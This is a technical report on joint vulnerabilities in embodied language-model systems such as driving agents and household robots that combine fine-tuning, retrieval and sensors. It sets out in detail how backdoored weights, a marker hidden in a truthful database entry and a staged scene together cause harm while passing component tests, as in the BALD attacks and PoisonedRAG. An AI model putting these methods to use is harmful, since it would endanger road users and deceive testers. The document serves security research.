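# Combined attack surfaces in embodied language-model systems that use fine-tuning, retrieval and sensors

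## Fine-tuning, retrieval and sensors in one robot

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to an input. A vision-language model also accepts images. Researchers now connect these models to cars, robot arms, household robots and other machines that move. An embodied system is a robot, vehicle or simulated agent that turns such a model's output into physical action.

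Builders of embodied systems often combine three techniques. They fine-tune a general model by training it further on task data, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They add retrieval, which finds stored text or past experience that resembles the current situation and adds it to the model's input. They also ground the model by tying its input and output to sensors, objects and actions in a physical scene. An outsider can attack the system through any of the three. Some attacks need two or three of them at once, so the system fails even though each part looks sound when checked alone. This pattern is called a joint vulnerability in this report.

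In a driving agent, for example, the camera might show a wet road with a lorry stopped in the lane ahead. A perception program turns the image into a short description. The system then searches a database of past driving cases for the most similar one, perhaps a scene with a parked van in which the driver slowed and moved left. A fine-tuned model receives the description and the past case and outputs a manoeuvre, which a conventional controller turns into braking and steering.

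### Why builders add each part

General-purpose language models often choose the wrong action when driving. *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* (Jiao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) measured how often several of them chose the right one. GPT-3.5 did so in 68.8% of cases on HighwayEnv, a simple motorway simulator, and 48% on scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded street driving. Fine-tuning raised those figures to 100% and 72%. LLaMA2-7B, a small open model, improved more when retrieval lengthened its input. Before fine-tuning, it could not keep to the required answer format and got 2% of the nuScenes cases right. After fine-tuning, it got 74% right.

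The usual argument for retrieval is that fine-tuning is expensive to repeat. *RAG-Driver* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) cites both the cost of retraining and catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones. A database avoids both problems because a builder can extend it without changing the model's weights. In *Retrieve, Don't Retrain* (2026), developers train a robot policy (the rule that maps what a robot perceives to what it does) once and then freeze it. They add each new task by appending demonstrations to a pool, and a cheap video of a human hand is enough. *Zero-Shot VLA Adaptation with Retrieved Guidance* (2026) reports that retrieval helps small models in particular, and those are the models that fit on a vehicle's own computer.

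How much fine-tuning helps depends on retrieval, and vice versa. *RAD* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system very similar to the driving agent above and tests it with and without each. The study divided 34,000 nuScenes scenes into 10,000 for fine-tuning, 20,000 for the database and 4,000 for testing. Fine-tuning taught the model to recognise objects and to judge their size and distance. At test time, the system compared the front camera image and a bird's-eye view of the new scene with those in the database. It retrieved the closest match, along with the manoeuvre the recorded car had performed, and asked the model to pick one manoeuvre. The figures below are the percentages of test scenes in which the model's answer exactly matched the recording.

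| Model | Neither part | Retrieval only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-2-2B | 21.9 | 21.5 | 15.4 | 26.1 |
| Qwen-VL-2-7B | 28.7 | 34.0 | 29.1 | 34.5 |
| Qwen-VL-2.5-3B | 13.2 | 12.4 | 21.6 | 25.4 |
| Qwen-VL-2.5-7B | 28.5 | 35.8 | 34.8 | 41.0 |

With the smallest model, retrieval alone did nothing useful and fine-tuning alone did harm, yet the two together beat the untouched model by four points. Nobody was attacking anything here. Even so, a tester who had tried each part separately would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the pair. (The best result, 41%, is also a long way from a car that anyone should ride in, although the measure is harsh: a slight shift to the left counts as a miss if the recorded car changed lane to the left.)

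The robot needs sensors for grounding, because its weights and database hold no information about the lorry that is in the road now. Only the controller can act on what the sensors detect.

### The closed loop

A chatbot's answer ends with the text. A car's answer moves the car, which changes what the camera sees next. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey of attacks and defences, write this loop as a chain. Its first half leads from the inputs to a plan,

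$$(u, m_t, o_t) \longrightarrow s_t \longrightarrow h_t \longrightarrow p_t$$

and its second half leads from the plan to a changed scene,

$$p_t \longrightarrow a_t \longrightarrow r_{t+1} \longrightarrow x_{t+1}$$

where the subscript $t$ counts time steps. In the driving example the symbols stand for the following.

- $u$ is the user's task, such as reaching an address.
- $m_t$ is context: conversation history, long-term memory and whatever the system has retrieved, here the case with the parked van.
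- $o_t$ is the raw observation, the camera image.
- $s_t$ is the structured world state that the system derives: a stationary lorry ahead, the left lane free.
- $h_t$ is the model's internal reasoning about that state.
- $p_t$ is the plan: slow down, then change lane.
- $a_t$ is the plan in executable form, for instance a target speed and a steering command.
- $r_{t+1}$ is the state of the machine as it carries out the command, such as its real speed and wheel angle.
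- $x_{t+1}$ is the state of the physical surroundings afterwards, with the car now in the left lane.

The camera then records $o_{t+1}$, and the loop starts again. Liu and colleagues warn that a small error at one step can grow over a long run, because each action shapes the next observation.

In the driving agent, the context $m_t$ depends on the observation $o_t$ because the agent uses the observed scene as its search query. The notation doesn't show this dependence, so it is easy to miss that someone who changes what the camera sees may also change which past case the agent retrieves. The notation also has no symbol for the weights, which are part of the rule, represented by the arrows, that takes the system from one state to the next. Someone can therefore tamper with the weights without altering any input.

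### Language planners and end-to-end models

The loop fits a language planner well. Separate modules perceive the scene, plan, and control the machine, and they exchange at least some information as text or in another readable format. An engineer who wants to know why the car changed lanes can therefore read the scene description, the retrieved case and the plan.

An end-to-end vision-language-action model, or VLA, puts perception, planning and action generation into one network. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, describe three components that modern VLAs share. A visual encoder turns camera images into numerical features. A language backbone combines the features with the instruction. An action decoder produces motor commands, either as a sequence of discrete tokens, much as a chatbot produces words, or as continuous values. In symbols the whole policy is

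$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)$$

the probability of an action $a_t$ given all observations so far and a language instruction $l$, with $\theta$ standing for the weights. Compared with the loop above, $s_t$, $h_t$ and $p_t$ have gone. Liu and colleagues note that an end-to-end VLA may not expose them at all, which leaves an inspector fewer places to look between the image and the movement.

Nearly all of these systems use fine-tuning. Developers typically start with a model trained on internet images and text, then fine-tune it on robot demonstrations. Some systems add retrieval, often to fetch recorded motion. *Robota-Embed* (2026) presents a method for searching recorded robot and human experience, in which action data mattered more than video for finding a good match. Recorded arm movements are much harder for a reviewer to check for poisoning by eye than sentences in a text database.

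The two designs overlap. *VLADriver-RAG* (2026) is labeled a VLA, but its driving system first converts camera images into an explicit scene graph, uses the graph to find similar expert cases, and then computes a path from camera and navigation data, vehicle state and the retrieved cases.

### Systems that join the parts

The early driving agent *DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023) is often described as a forerunner of these designs, though it had only two of the three ingredients and lacked fine-tuning. It ran an off-the-shelf language model in the HighwayEnv simulator. A program described the traffic in words, the system retrieved similar situations from memory (a store that the agent writes to during use), and the model chose an action. After each drive, the model reviewed its decisions, corrected those that had led to a collision and stored the results. DiLu depended heavily on this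 memory. Without recalled cases, the agent typically survived fewer than 5 of the 30 steps in a drive, but with 40 stored cases the median rose above 25.

RAG-Driver combined fine-tuning, retrieval and sensor data. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 16,000 question-and-answer pairs about driving videos. Given a new clip and the car's speed, course, acceleration and curvature, the system retrieved the two most relevant past cases. It then described the driving action, justified it and predicted the next control signals. The tests used recorded video, so the predictions did not control a car.

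Several later systems have the same design. *Continuously Learning, Adapting, and Improving* (2024) introduced LeapAD, which paired a vision-language model with a memory bank and a small decision model and drove in closed loop in the CARLA simulator. *Chain-of-Thought for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, lists a successor, LeapVAD, with better retrieval of similar cases. RAD combines fine-tuning, retrieval and sensors. So does *RICL* (2025), which adds retrieval to a robot-arm VLA that other developers had made by fine-tuning a vision-language model on many robot trajectories. *MTRDrive* (2025) lets a driving model consult both a base of past experience and a set of software tools. The policy in *Retrieve, Don't Retrain* reads retrieved trajectories at every control step and has run on a real robot. *Robota-Embed* also has a task memory but leaves its main model, GPT-6 Astra, frozen.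 As general models improve, some builders may decide they don't need fine-tuning.

An older system went furthest from the laboratory. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control*, put a fine-tuned model, a camera and a retrieval memory into a 2019 Lexus and tested it on a track with seven participants, always with a human in the driver's seat. The memory stored each user's past instructions and feedback. In a trial with three participants, they took over control on 6.67% of occasions with the memory and 24.44% without it. Another module chose the car's path, and the model only set the parameters that determined how briskly or gently the car followed it.

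Li and colleagues write that VLAs in general are spreading beyond laboratories into driving, health care and industry. The research literature described here contains no evidence that systems combining fine-tuning, retrieval and sensors are in everyday public service. This absence is weak evidence about commercial products, because their makers have no duty to publish their designs.

### Who can alter which part

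Liu and colleagues classify an attack by the attack surface where the adversary first gets in. They define an attack surface as a boundary where an adversary can directly alter something the system relies on. At least four kinds of people have access to the driving agent's boundaries.

A model publisher controls the weights. Jiao and colleagues assume an attacker who fine-tunes a model for driving, uploads it to a public platform and attracts users with its good performance. A database contributor controls some of the past cases and may have no access to anything else. A passer-by controls part of the scene and can leave an object by the road or put up a sign without using a computer. A user gives the agent its task, and in the Lexus the user's feedback also went into the memory, so one person could influence both $u$ and later values of $m_t$. Liu and colleagues add intruders who break into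 the machine's internal network. These intruders can do great damage, but they are also a threat to systems without a language model.

What these people can do with their access goes by a handful of names.

A *backdoor* is behaviour that a model has been trained to show only when a chosen condition, the *trigger*, is met. For example, the publisher's model might drive well except that it accelerates when a particular object stands at the roadside. The trigger here is the object, but it could also be a word in the model's input or a state of the robot, such as the position of its joints. Ordinary driving tests will not reveal this backdoor unless a tester happens to include the object.

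*Poisoning* means placing altered items in training data, a database or a memory. The publisher may have created the backdoor by poisoning the fine-tuning data. The contributor can poison the database by adding a case in which a car meets a stationary lorry and the recorded "correct" response is to speed up. This leaves the weights unchanged and affects the agent only when it retrieves that case. Poisoning a memory can have a lasting effect. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists repeated unsafe behaviour among the dangers of a corrupted experience store.

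*Prompt injection* is text from an untrusted source that the model treats as an instruction. For example, a passer-by could put up a sign worded like an order to the car. If the agent obeys, the camera has still worked correctly. Liu and colleagues explain that the mistake is to treat a description of the world as a command. Dazzling the camera or forging its signal is a sensor attack, which requires different protection.

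The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked trials in which the attacker's intended behaviour occurs. If a tester puts the trigger object into 50 scenes and the car accelerates in 40 of them, the rate is 80%. If the car swerves into a ditch in the other ten, the rate is still 80%, because the attacker wanted acceleration. The rate also depends on which trials are counted. For an attack through the database, a researcher can count every scene the attacker targeted or only those in which the agent retrieved the poisoned case, and the two rates can differ widely.

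## What makes a vulnerability joint

A joint vulnerability is a failure that requires particular states of two or more components and does not occur if any one of them is clean. For the driving agent, the components are the weights, the database of past cases and the scene in front of the car. Clean weights are the ones the builder meant to install. A clean database contains only cases that happened as recorded, and a clean scene is ordinary traffic that nobody has staged.

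A failure counts as "absent" when it happens no more often than in the fully clean system, because driving models choose wrong actions fairly often even when nobody is attacking them.

A joint attack is harder to carry out than an ordinary one because every change has to be in place at the same time, but it is also easier to conceal. The defender can stop it by restoring any one of the changed components, even without learning about the others.

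### Three patterns that look similar

Suppose a stranger can poison an agent's database, a laser can blind its camera, and either attack alone is enough to cause a crash. The agent then has two separate weaknesses, and the laser attack still works if the builder repairs the database. More weaknesses like these would make the system more vulnerable, but none of them would be joint.

A chain is easier to mistake for a joint vulnerability because many modules misbehave in it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) describes an attacker's instruction that enters through a poisoned document, disguised with unusual characters, and makes the model disclose its hidden prompt and then call a tool that has too much authority. Natanzi and Tang call such attacks compositional. Although several stages fail, the attacker alters only the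 document. Every later stage is in its usual state and processes the bad input as it would any other, so a defender has nothing to restore in those stages.

One component can also make another easier to attack. For example, a malicious sign might fool a car in 20% of trials before a careless round of fine-tuning and in 60% afterward. A builder who tested only the original model would underestimate the danger. But because the sign already worked on that model, the vulnerability is amplified rather than joint.

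### Eight combinations

An idealised version of the driving agent makes the definition easier to check. A model publisher has fine-tuned the model to accelerate only if the retrieved case carries a certain mark and the scene contains a certain object. Someone else has put a marked case in the database, and a third person can place the object by the road. The weights, the retrieved entry and the scene are each either clean or altered, which gives eight combinations. In the table, 1 means the car causes harm and 0 means it doesn't. The last column describes a different car with three separate weaknesses, each of which can cause harm on its own.

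| Weights | Retrieved entry | Scene | Sign in the interaction term | Harm: joint vulnerability | Harm: three separate weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | clean | − | 0 | 0 |
| altered | clean | clean | + | 0 | 1 |
| clean | altered | clean | + | 0 | 1 |
| clean | clean | altered | + | 0 | 1 |
| altered | altered | clean | − | 0 | 1 |
| altered | clean | altered | − | 0 | 1 |
| clean | altered | altered | − | 0 | 1 |
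| altered | altered | altered | + | 1 | 1 |

A tester who changes one thing at a time covers four of the eight combinations, including the one with no changes, and the car passes each test. Testing the changes in pairs covers three more, which the car also passes, leaving only the combination of all three changes untested.

An interaction term measures how far the effect of several changes together differs from what their smaller combinations would predict. Let $Y_{wrs}$ be the rate of harm, with a 1 in the subscript for each altered component, in the order weights, retrieved entry, scene. With a clean scene, the interaction between the weights and the entry is

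$$Y_{110} - Y_{100} - Y_{010} + Y_{000} = 0 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 0$$

and with an altered scene it is

$$Y_{111} - Y_{101} - Y_{011} + Y_{001} = 1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1.$$

The three-way interaction is the second quantity minus the first:

$$I = Y_{111} - Y_{110} - Y_{101} - Y_{011} + Y_{100} + Y_{010} + Y_{001} - Y_{000} = 1.$$

Real rates are rarely 0 or 1. If the car caused harm in 90% of trials with all three changes and in 2% of trials for every other combination, the term would be 0.88.

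A large interaction term doesn't prove that a vulnerability is joint. For the car with three separate weaknesses, the sum is $1 - 3 + 3 - 0$, which is also 1, because harm can't exceed 100%. Once one change has crashed the car, the other two can't increase the harm. A tester therefore also needs the individual rates, and can call a vulnerability joint only if all seven combinations with at least one clean component stay at the clean system's rate.

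A three-way term of zero doesn't rule out a joint vulnerability between two components either. If the model accelerates whenever it sees the object, regardless of what it has retrieved, harm occurs in two rows of the table. Those rows cancel in the three-way term, but the interaction between weights and scene alone is 1.

The answer can also depend on where the tester sets a component's boundary. Suppose the scene matters only because it makes the agent retrieve the marked case. A tester who inserts that case into the model's input by hand will then see harm in an ordinary scene, so the vulnerability will appear to involve the weights and the retrieved entry but not the scene. A tester who instead changes the database, as the contributor did, will find that the scene is also involved, because the agent doesn't retrieve the marked case without it. The second test better reflects what an attacker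 must do. One attack by Jiao and colleagues, which combines a trained condition with planted database text, has roughly this structure.

### Hard cases

A robot that reads a malicious sign and obeys it has a vulnerability in one component, the scene. One could object that the robot's readiness to obey signs is a second necessary condition. It is, but it is a feature of the clean model. Every attack exploits some unaltered feature of its target, and if those features counted, all vulnerabilities would be joint. The case changes if the model ignored signs until a particular round of fine-tuning. Then there is a clean state of the weights in which the sign does nothing, and the vulnerability is joint, even if the developer who did the fine-tuning was honest. (The definition needs an altered state. It doesn't need a villain behind each one.)

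A backdoor triggered by a rare object is joint between weights and scene, because the altered model behaves well without the object and a clean model ignores it. If the trigger is a common object, such as a traffic cone, the altered weights are enough to cause harm, because the model will encounter the trigger on ordinary streets without anybody staging a scene. Liu and colleagues assign object-triggered backdoors primarily to the model's supply chain, whatever activates them later, because the adversary first got in there. This is compatible with the definition of a joint vulnerability, which concerns the conditions for failure rather than the point of entry.

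Whether a false database entry creates a joint vulnerability depends on whether the attacker must also alter the scene. The contributor's case, in which a car met a stationary lorry and sped up, could mislead a clean model. Lorries stop in the road every day, so the attacker would need to alter only the database. If the entry resembled only a strange arrangement of objects that the attacker had to set up, the attack would need both the false entry and the altered scene. Liu and colleagues summarise an attack that could be joint in this way. A few poisoned examples in the model's input led it to write defective programs or plans under specific textual or visual conditions, without any change to its weights.

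The most difficult case is an attacker who already controls the weights. They could train the model to crash in every scene, without needing a database or a roadside object, but a model that always crashed would fail its first test drive. Liu and colleagues note that good backdoors are optimised to preserve performance on ordinary tasks, and the added conditions keep the harmful behaviour hidden. For the particular weights that the attacker has released, the vulnerability is joint, and a clean database prevents the harm. That protection ends if the attacker releases a new model with a different trigger, and a definition that compares fixed states can't determine whether they will.

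### Entry points and paths

Liu and colleagues describe an attack by four items,

$$\mathcal{A} = \langle B_0, M, P, E \rangle$$

where $B_0$ is the first boundary that the adversary compromises, $M$ is the method, $P = (B_1, \ldots, B_k)$ is the series of later boundaries that the effect crosses, and $E$ is the final security effect. For the obeyed sign, $B_0$ is the physical scene and $M$ is prompt injection. $P$ runs through the encoding of the image, planning and the generation of an action, and $E$ is whatever the robot then does. If the adversary had shone a light into the camera instead, $B_0$ would be the sensor, even if the robot ended up doing exactly the same thing.

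A classification by final outcome would put both attacks in one group, although they need different protection.

Liu and colleagues determine the entry point, $B_0$, by asking twelve yes-or-no questions in order and stopping at the first "yes". The first question is whether malicious influence entered through training, fine-tuning or the distribution of a model or component. The answer is "yes" for the car in the eight-combination example, so the entry point is the supply chain and the later questions about retrieval and the scene are not asked.

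The survey partly makes up for this by allowing several labels per attack and by writing a triggered backdoor as a chain in which the trigger appears above an arrow. But $P$ lists the boundaries that the effect crosses, so a planner that merely passes on a bad input can occupy the same kind of place in it as a database in which somebody had to plant an entry. A component can also drop out of the survey's records. They list the work of Jiao and colleagues under the supply chain, user instructions and world state, but not under context, memory and retrieval, although one of the attacks in that work uses planted database text. Only two of the survey's 58 attack records carry the retrieval label, so one more would have raised the count by half.

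A fuller description would replace the single $B_0$ with a set of entry points, and specify the state each must be in and whether the attack needs all of them or any one. The rates for the eight combinations are the evidence for this last point.

### Older results on connecting secure systems

Computer scientists met a related problem in the 1980s, when they designed machines to handle secret and public data together. One of their security requirements was noninterference, which means that secret inputs must not affect what a person without clearance can observe. Some such requirements can fail when engineers connect systems that each meet them, a problem that *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) addresses.

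*Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*, a 1996 report by Brackin, Foley, McCullough and colleagues, works through a counterexample concerning deducibility security, a version of the requirement that applies to machines whose inputs do not fully determine their behaviour. A machine meets this version if nothing the public can observe rules out any sequence of secret inputs.

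Machine A receives and sends secret messages. At some point it emits a public signal, "stop", and then a public "odd" or "even", according to the total number of secret messages it has received and sent so far. Either word is compatible with any number of secret inputs, because A can always send one more secret message before it stops. Machine B works the same way, except that it receives "stop" from outside. Each machine meets the requirement on its own.

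Now an engineer connects the two machines, so that A's secret outputs and its "stop" signal go to B, and B's secret outputs go to A. Each message between the machines adds one to both counts, so the counts can differ only if secret messages have arrived from elsewhere. A member of the public who sees A emit "odd" and B emit "even" can deduce that at least one such message has arrived. The leak is small, but Brackin and colleagues point out that people can combine small leaks into large ones.

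The trouble is that B does not control the "stop" signal. If a secret message arrives just before the signal, B's public answer changes, and B has no chance to send another message that would hide the change. McCullough's remedy was a stricter property called restrictiveness, under which a secret input may not change any part of a machine's state that affects its later public behaviour. McCullough (1990) reports in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* that connecting restrictive systems produces another restrictive system.

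In *Applying noninterference to composition of systems*, Shi, McDermid and Moffett (1993) argue that strict properties of this kind may demand too much of the components. They take into account how the components are actually connected, and state what each one relies on from its surroundings and what it guarantees in return.

Other researchers asked which connections cause the damage. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, found that a family of security properties generally survives when systems run side by side or when one feeds the next, but that only a few of the properties survive when outputs return as inputs. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition without feedback, and gave a method for preserving it with feedback. Mantel (2002), in *On the Composition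 of Secure Systems*, derived many of these results from a single lemma. He also showed that a connected system can have a security property that nobody has proved for its parts, for instance when the secret and public components have no physical link.

McLean explains that the standard theory of composition didn't help because it deals with properties that an engineer can check one run at a time, such as "the car never exceeds 50 km/h". Noninterference and similar properties concern the whole set of possible runs, because they depend on whether the public would have seen the same thing if the secrets had been different. Jointness also depends on comparing possible runs. A recording of one crash can't establish it, because we also need to know what the car would have done with clean weights, a clean database or a clean scene.

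### How far the comparison holds

The classical work supports the general point that checking the parts may not establish whether the whole is secure. Its finding about feedback is also a concern for robotics, since an embodied system's actions determine what it observes next. But it is only a loose model of joint vulnerabilities, because machines A and B leak while both work exactly as designed, whereas the car in the eight-combination example is harmless until someone alters three of its components.

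The classical requirement is also too strong for a car. McLean notes that it can be reversed to protect integrity, so that untrusted inputs have no effect on trusted outputs. But a pedestrian who steps into the road is an untrusted input and should affect the brakes. The builder has to permit some influence from the scene and forbid the rest, which is much harder to express than a complete ban.

Language models make limits on influence harder to enforce. Engineers enforce these limits by labelling each piece of data with its source and tracking the labels through the program. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper, calls tracking through a language model an open problem. For now, a cautious engineer must give the output every label that any input had. Every command, including one to brake, would then carry the labels of the camera image, the retrieved case and the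 user's request, so the labels could not distinguish one command from another. The proofs for restrictive machines also depend on an exact description of how each state leads to the next. Nobody has such a description for a large model, and further fine-tuning would change the behaviour it described.

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, leave the language model out of the proof. They treat it as hostile and write contracts for the ordinary software around it. Each contract specifies a component's input assumptions, its output guarantees, the fields it must preserve and the changes it may make. This is close to what Shi and colleagues proposed in 1993. In tests on software agents, the full system let through no harmful effect in 2,560 attack instances, while the best version with some checks missing let through 65.6%.

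Zheng and Yang, who run a security company, present these as conformance tests of their own design, not as an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed. They also don't claim to verify that a trusted source supplied true information. A contract could therefore confirm that a past driving case came from an approved contributor and reached the model unchanged, even if the car in that case never sped up towards a lorry.

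## A backdoor split between model, database and scene

Jiao and colleagues built systems that fail in much the same way as the idealised car with eight combinations of clean and altered parts. They posted their study in May 2024 and presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They argued that earlier research on attacks against language models had not addressed the security problems that arise from combining fine-tuning, retrieval and grounding. They called their set of attacks BALD, short for Backdoor Attacks against LLM-based Decision-making. The survey *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) describes BALD as the first comprehensive framework for backdoors in embodied agents.

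BALD consists of three attacks, which differ in how the trigger reaches the model. In the word attack, an attacker inserts an unusual phrase into the description of the current scene. In the scene attack, the surroundings are the trigger. In the knowledge attack, the attacker puts the phrase in the database, and the agent retrieves it when it encounters a particular scene. Only the knowledge attack needs altered weights, an altered database and a particular scene at the same time.

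### What the attacker needs

All three attacks begin with the model publisher introduced earlier, who in this case offers models for household robots as well as cars. The publisher runs all the fine-tuning and can use as much poisoned data as the backdoor needs, as long as the model still performs well on ordinary tasks and doesn't misbehave by accident.

Once a builder has installed the model, the word attack requires access to the running system, because the attacker has to change the model's input while the car is driving. The knowledge attack requires less access. Jiao and colleagues assume that the attacker can plant text in the database, and can query the retriever and see the results without knowing how the retriever works.

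This attack is still hard to set up, because the same builder has to download the publisher's model and accept a database entry from somebody who knows the model's trigger. One attacker could supply both, perhaps by offering the model together with a starter collection of driving cases. Jiao and colleagues don't estimate how often this opportunity would arise.

### Three objectives

The study formulates the attacker's three simultaneous goals as minimisation problems. Let $M_{\theta_0}$ be a benign model and $M_{\theta'}$ the backdoored one. Each model receives a set of worked examples $d$, which can include retrieved cases, and a description $q$ of the current situation. The trigger is $t$, and $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the response the attacker wants. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as two responses differ more, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over many inputs.

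The attack should work when the trigger is present:

$$\min_{\theta',\,t}\; \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(M_{\theta'}(d,q,t),\; r_{\text{attack}}\big)\big]$$

Without the trigger, the backdoored model should respond like the benign one:

$$\min_{\theta'}\; \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(M_{\theta'}(d,q),\; M_{\theta_0}(d,q)\big)\big]$$

And the trigger should make no difference to a benign model:

$$\min_{t}\; \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(M_{\theta_0}(d,q,t),\; M_{\theta_0}(d,q)\big)\big]$$

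Together, these objectives produce an attack that passes component tests. Running the suspect model on ordinary inputs checks the second quantity and feeding the suspect text to a trusted model checks the third, but the attacker has already made both small. Harm occurs only when the model with altered weights receives the trigger, so an attacker who achieved all three objectives perfectly would have built a joint vulnerability with an interaction term of 1.

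### The test systems

Jiao and colleagues used GPT-3.5, LLaMA2-7B and PaLM 2, and tried the attacks in three settings. All three models date from 2023 or earlier, and their developers have replaced them several times since.

In HighwayEnv, a program described the traffic on a two-lane motorway, including how long the car would take to hit something in each lane (the time to collision). The model was supposed to choose the lane with the longer time, but the attacker wanted it to choose the lane with the shorter one.

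The second setting used recorded nuScenes drives for ordinary traffic and the CARLA simulator for staged scenes with a grey rubbish bin in the road. GPT-4 turned the camera images into written descriptions. The model under test could change lane left or right, speed up, slow down, or carry on, and the attacker wanted it to speed up.

In VirtualHome, which simulates a household robot, the model wrote a short program of actions such as walking to a room or picking up an object. The attacker wanted the robot to put a knife on a bed.

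The system used Sentence-BERT to convert the current description and each stored one into vectors, then retrieved the one entry whose vector was closest in direction to that of the current description.

### A true entry with a marker in it

The knowledge attack works as follows in a driving agent.

1. The publisher fine-tunes the model to drive normally unless the retrieved case contains a certain phrase, the marker. If it does, the model makes the harmful decision.
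2. A contributor adds a past case to the database. The case describes a distinctive scene and recommends the safe manoeuvre, but its wording includes the marker.
3. The car later meets a similar scene, by chance or because somebody arranged it.
4. The agent describes the scene in words and searches the database. The planted case resembles the description more closely than any other entry does, so the retriever returns it.
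5. The model receives the planted case along with an accurate description of the current scene. The marker activates the backdoor.

In one published example, the planted case records the correct choice of a lane with 7.7 seconds to collision over one with 4.8 seconds. The car itself has 1.2 seconds to collision in the left lane and 4.2 seconds in the right. The backdoored model uses an invented rule associated with the marker, rates the left lane as safer and keeps the car there.

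Nobody has touched the live query, which contains only what the car observed. The planted case gives sound advice, the scene breaks no rule and the user has asked for nothing unusual. Jiao and colleagues make the point that each of these looks harmless in isolation. The database is not clean in the sense used in the previous section, because somebody has added a phrase to the record, but a reviewer who checks only whether the advice is correct would approve it. (The printed example is a little less tidy than that. It puts the car in the left lane in one line and in the right lane a few lines later, which a careful reviewer might notice. The recommended lane is correct either way.)

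### Why earlier database poisoning was harder

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) planted false texts in the databases of question-answering systems without changing the models. They found that a planted text had to meet two conditions for the attack to work.

The retrieval condition is that the text must rank among the few that the system fetches. For a question $Q$ and a stored text $T$, the system computes a similarity score

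$$S(Q,T) = \mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\, f_T(T)\big)$$

where $f_Q$ and $f_T$ turn the question and the text into vectors, and it fetches the texts with the highest scores. The generation condition is that the text, once fetched, must lead the model to the attacker's chosen answer.

These conditions can conflict. A copy of the question is the text most similar to it, but it contains no answer for the system to repeat. Zou and colleagues tested several kinds of planted text on Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions with a database of about 2.7 million texts. They planted five texts for each target question, and the system fetched five texts per question. The results below are for PaLM 2.

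| Planted text | Planted texts that the system fetched (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the question | 100 | 3 |
| Character string optimised to force the answer | 0 | 2 |
| Plausible false statement | 48 | 69 |
| PoisonedRAG text | 96 | 97 |

The first text meets only the retrieval condition. The second fails because the system never retrieves it. The false statement does fairly well, since one or two copies among the five retrieved texts may be enough. On HotpotQA, another question dataset, the false statement succeeded every time, so the conflict does not arise with every dataset.

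Zou and colleagues got around it by writing each text in two parts, one for each condition. The text as a whole still had to make a false claim that the model would accept.

The knowledge attack in BALD assigns the two conditions to different components. The scene description only has to make the agent retrieve the entry. The marker and the altered weights produce the harmful response, so the entry doesn't need persuasive text. The attacker can make it resemble the target scene as closely as possible and keep every fact in it correct.

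Jiao and colleagues say this solves a problem that the earlier approach struggled with, which is hard to reconcile with that approach's 97% success rate. A clearer advantage is that the planted entry can be true, so a reviewer looking for falsehoods won't catch it. The attack also doesn't depend on particular facts, because the marker in BALD triggers the same trained decision in any scene that retrieves it. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), by contrast, one kind of planted text misled a system about its target question but not about a different question that drew on the same knowledge, so the researchers had to design a second kind.

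The drawback is that the attacker must supply the model, which Zou and colleagues don't require. BALD's attacker can also query the retriever. Jiao and colleagues describe their assumption as the "black-box" setting of PoisonedRAG, but in that setting the attacker cannot query the retriever. Querying lets an attacker check in advance whether a description of the target scene retrieves the planted entry.

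### Harmless apart, harmful together

The HighwayEnv results for GPT-3.5 with retrieval show the interaction most clearly. The marker changed the accuracy of a model with benign fine-tuning by 0.0 points. The backdoored model chose the correct lane in 100% of cases without the marker, and the attack succeeded in 100% of cases with it.

There were only two lanes, so any wrong choice of lane was the one the attacker wanted. The published accuracies can therefore be converted into rates of harm and compared across all four combinations of weights and marker. The rates in the first three columns are upper limits, because an answer that named no lane would also count as an error.

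| Model with retrieval | Benign weights, no marker (%) | Benign weights, marker (%) | Backdoored weights, no marker (%) | Backdoored weights, marker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 3.2 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 96.8 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 95.2 |

For GPT-3.5 the interaction term between weights and marker is

$$1.00 - 0.00 - 0.00 + 0.00 = 1.00.$$

It is 0.94 for LLaMA2-7B and 0.93 for PaLM 2. The rates also stay within two points of the fully clean system's when one component is clean. By the definition in the previous section, this is about as strong a demonstration of a joint vulnerability between two components as a simulator can provide.

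There is less evidence for the third component, the scene. By design, an ordinary scene should not retrieve the planted entry, so the car should drive normally. To confirm this, a tester would run the agent through ordinary traffic with both the backdoored weights and the marked database. Jiao and colleagues measured how often the scene attack triggered falsely but reported no such figure for the knowledge attack.

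The household results follow the same pattern. With retrieval, the backdoored robot put the knife on the bed in every attacked trial, while in normal use it completed 40% of its tasks, the same share as a robot with benign fine-tuning.

### Retrieval times activation

On nuScenes the knowledge attack succeeded in only 35.5% of the target scenes. Jiao and colleagues report a second figure beside it, 100%, for the scenes in which the agent retrieved a planted entry. The two fit together as a product:

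$$P(\text{attack}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{harmful decision} \mid \text{retrieved}) = 0.355 \times 1.00 = 0.355.$$

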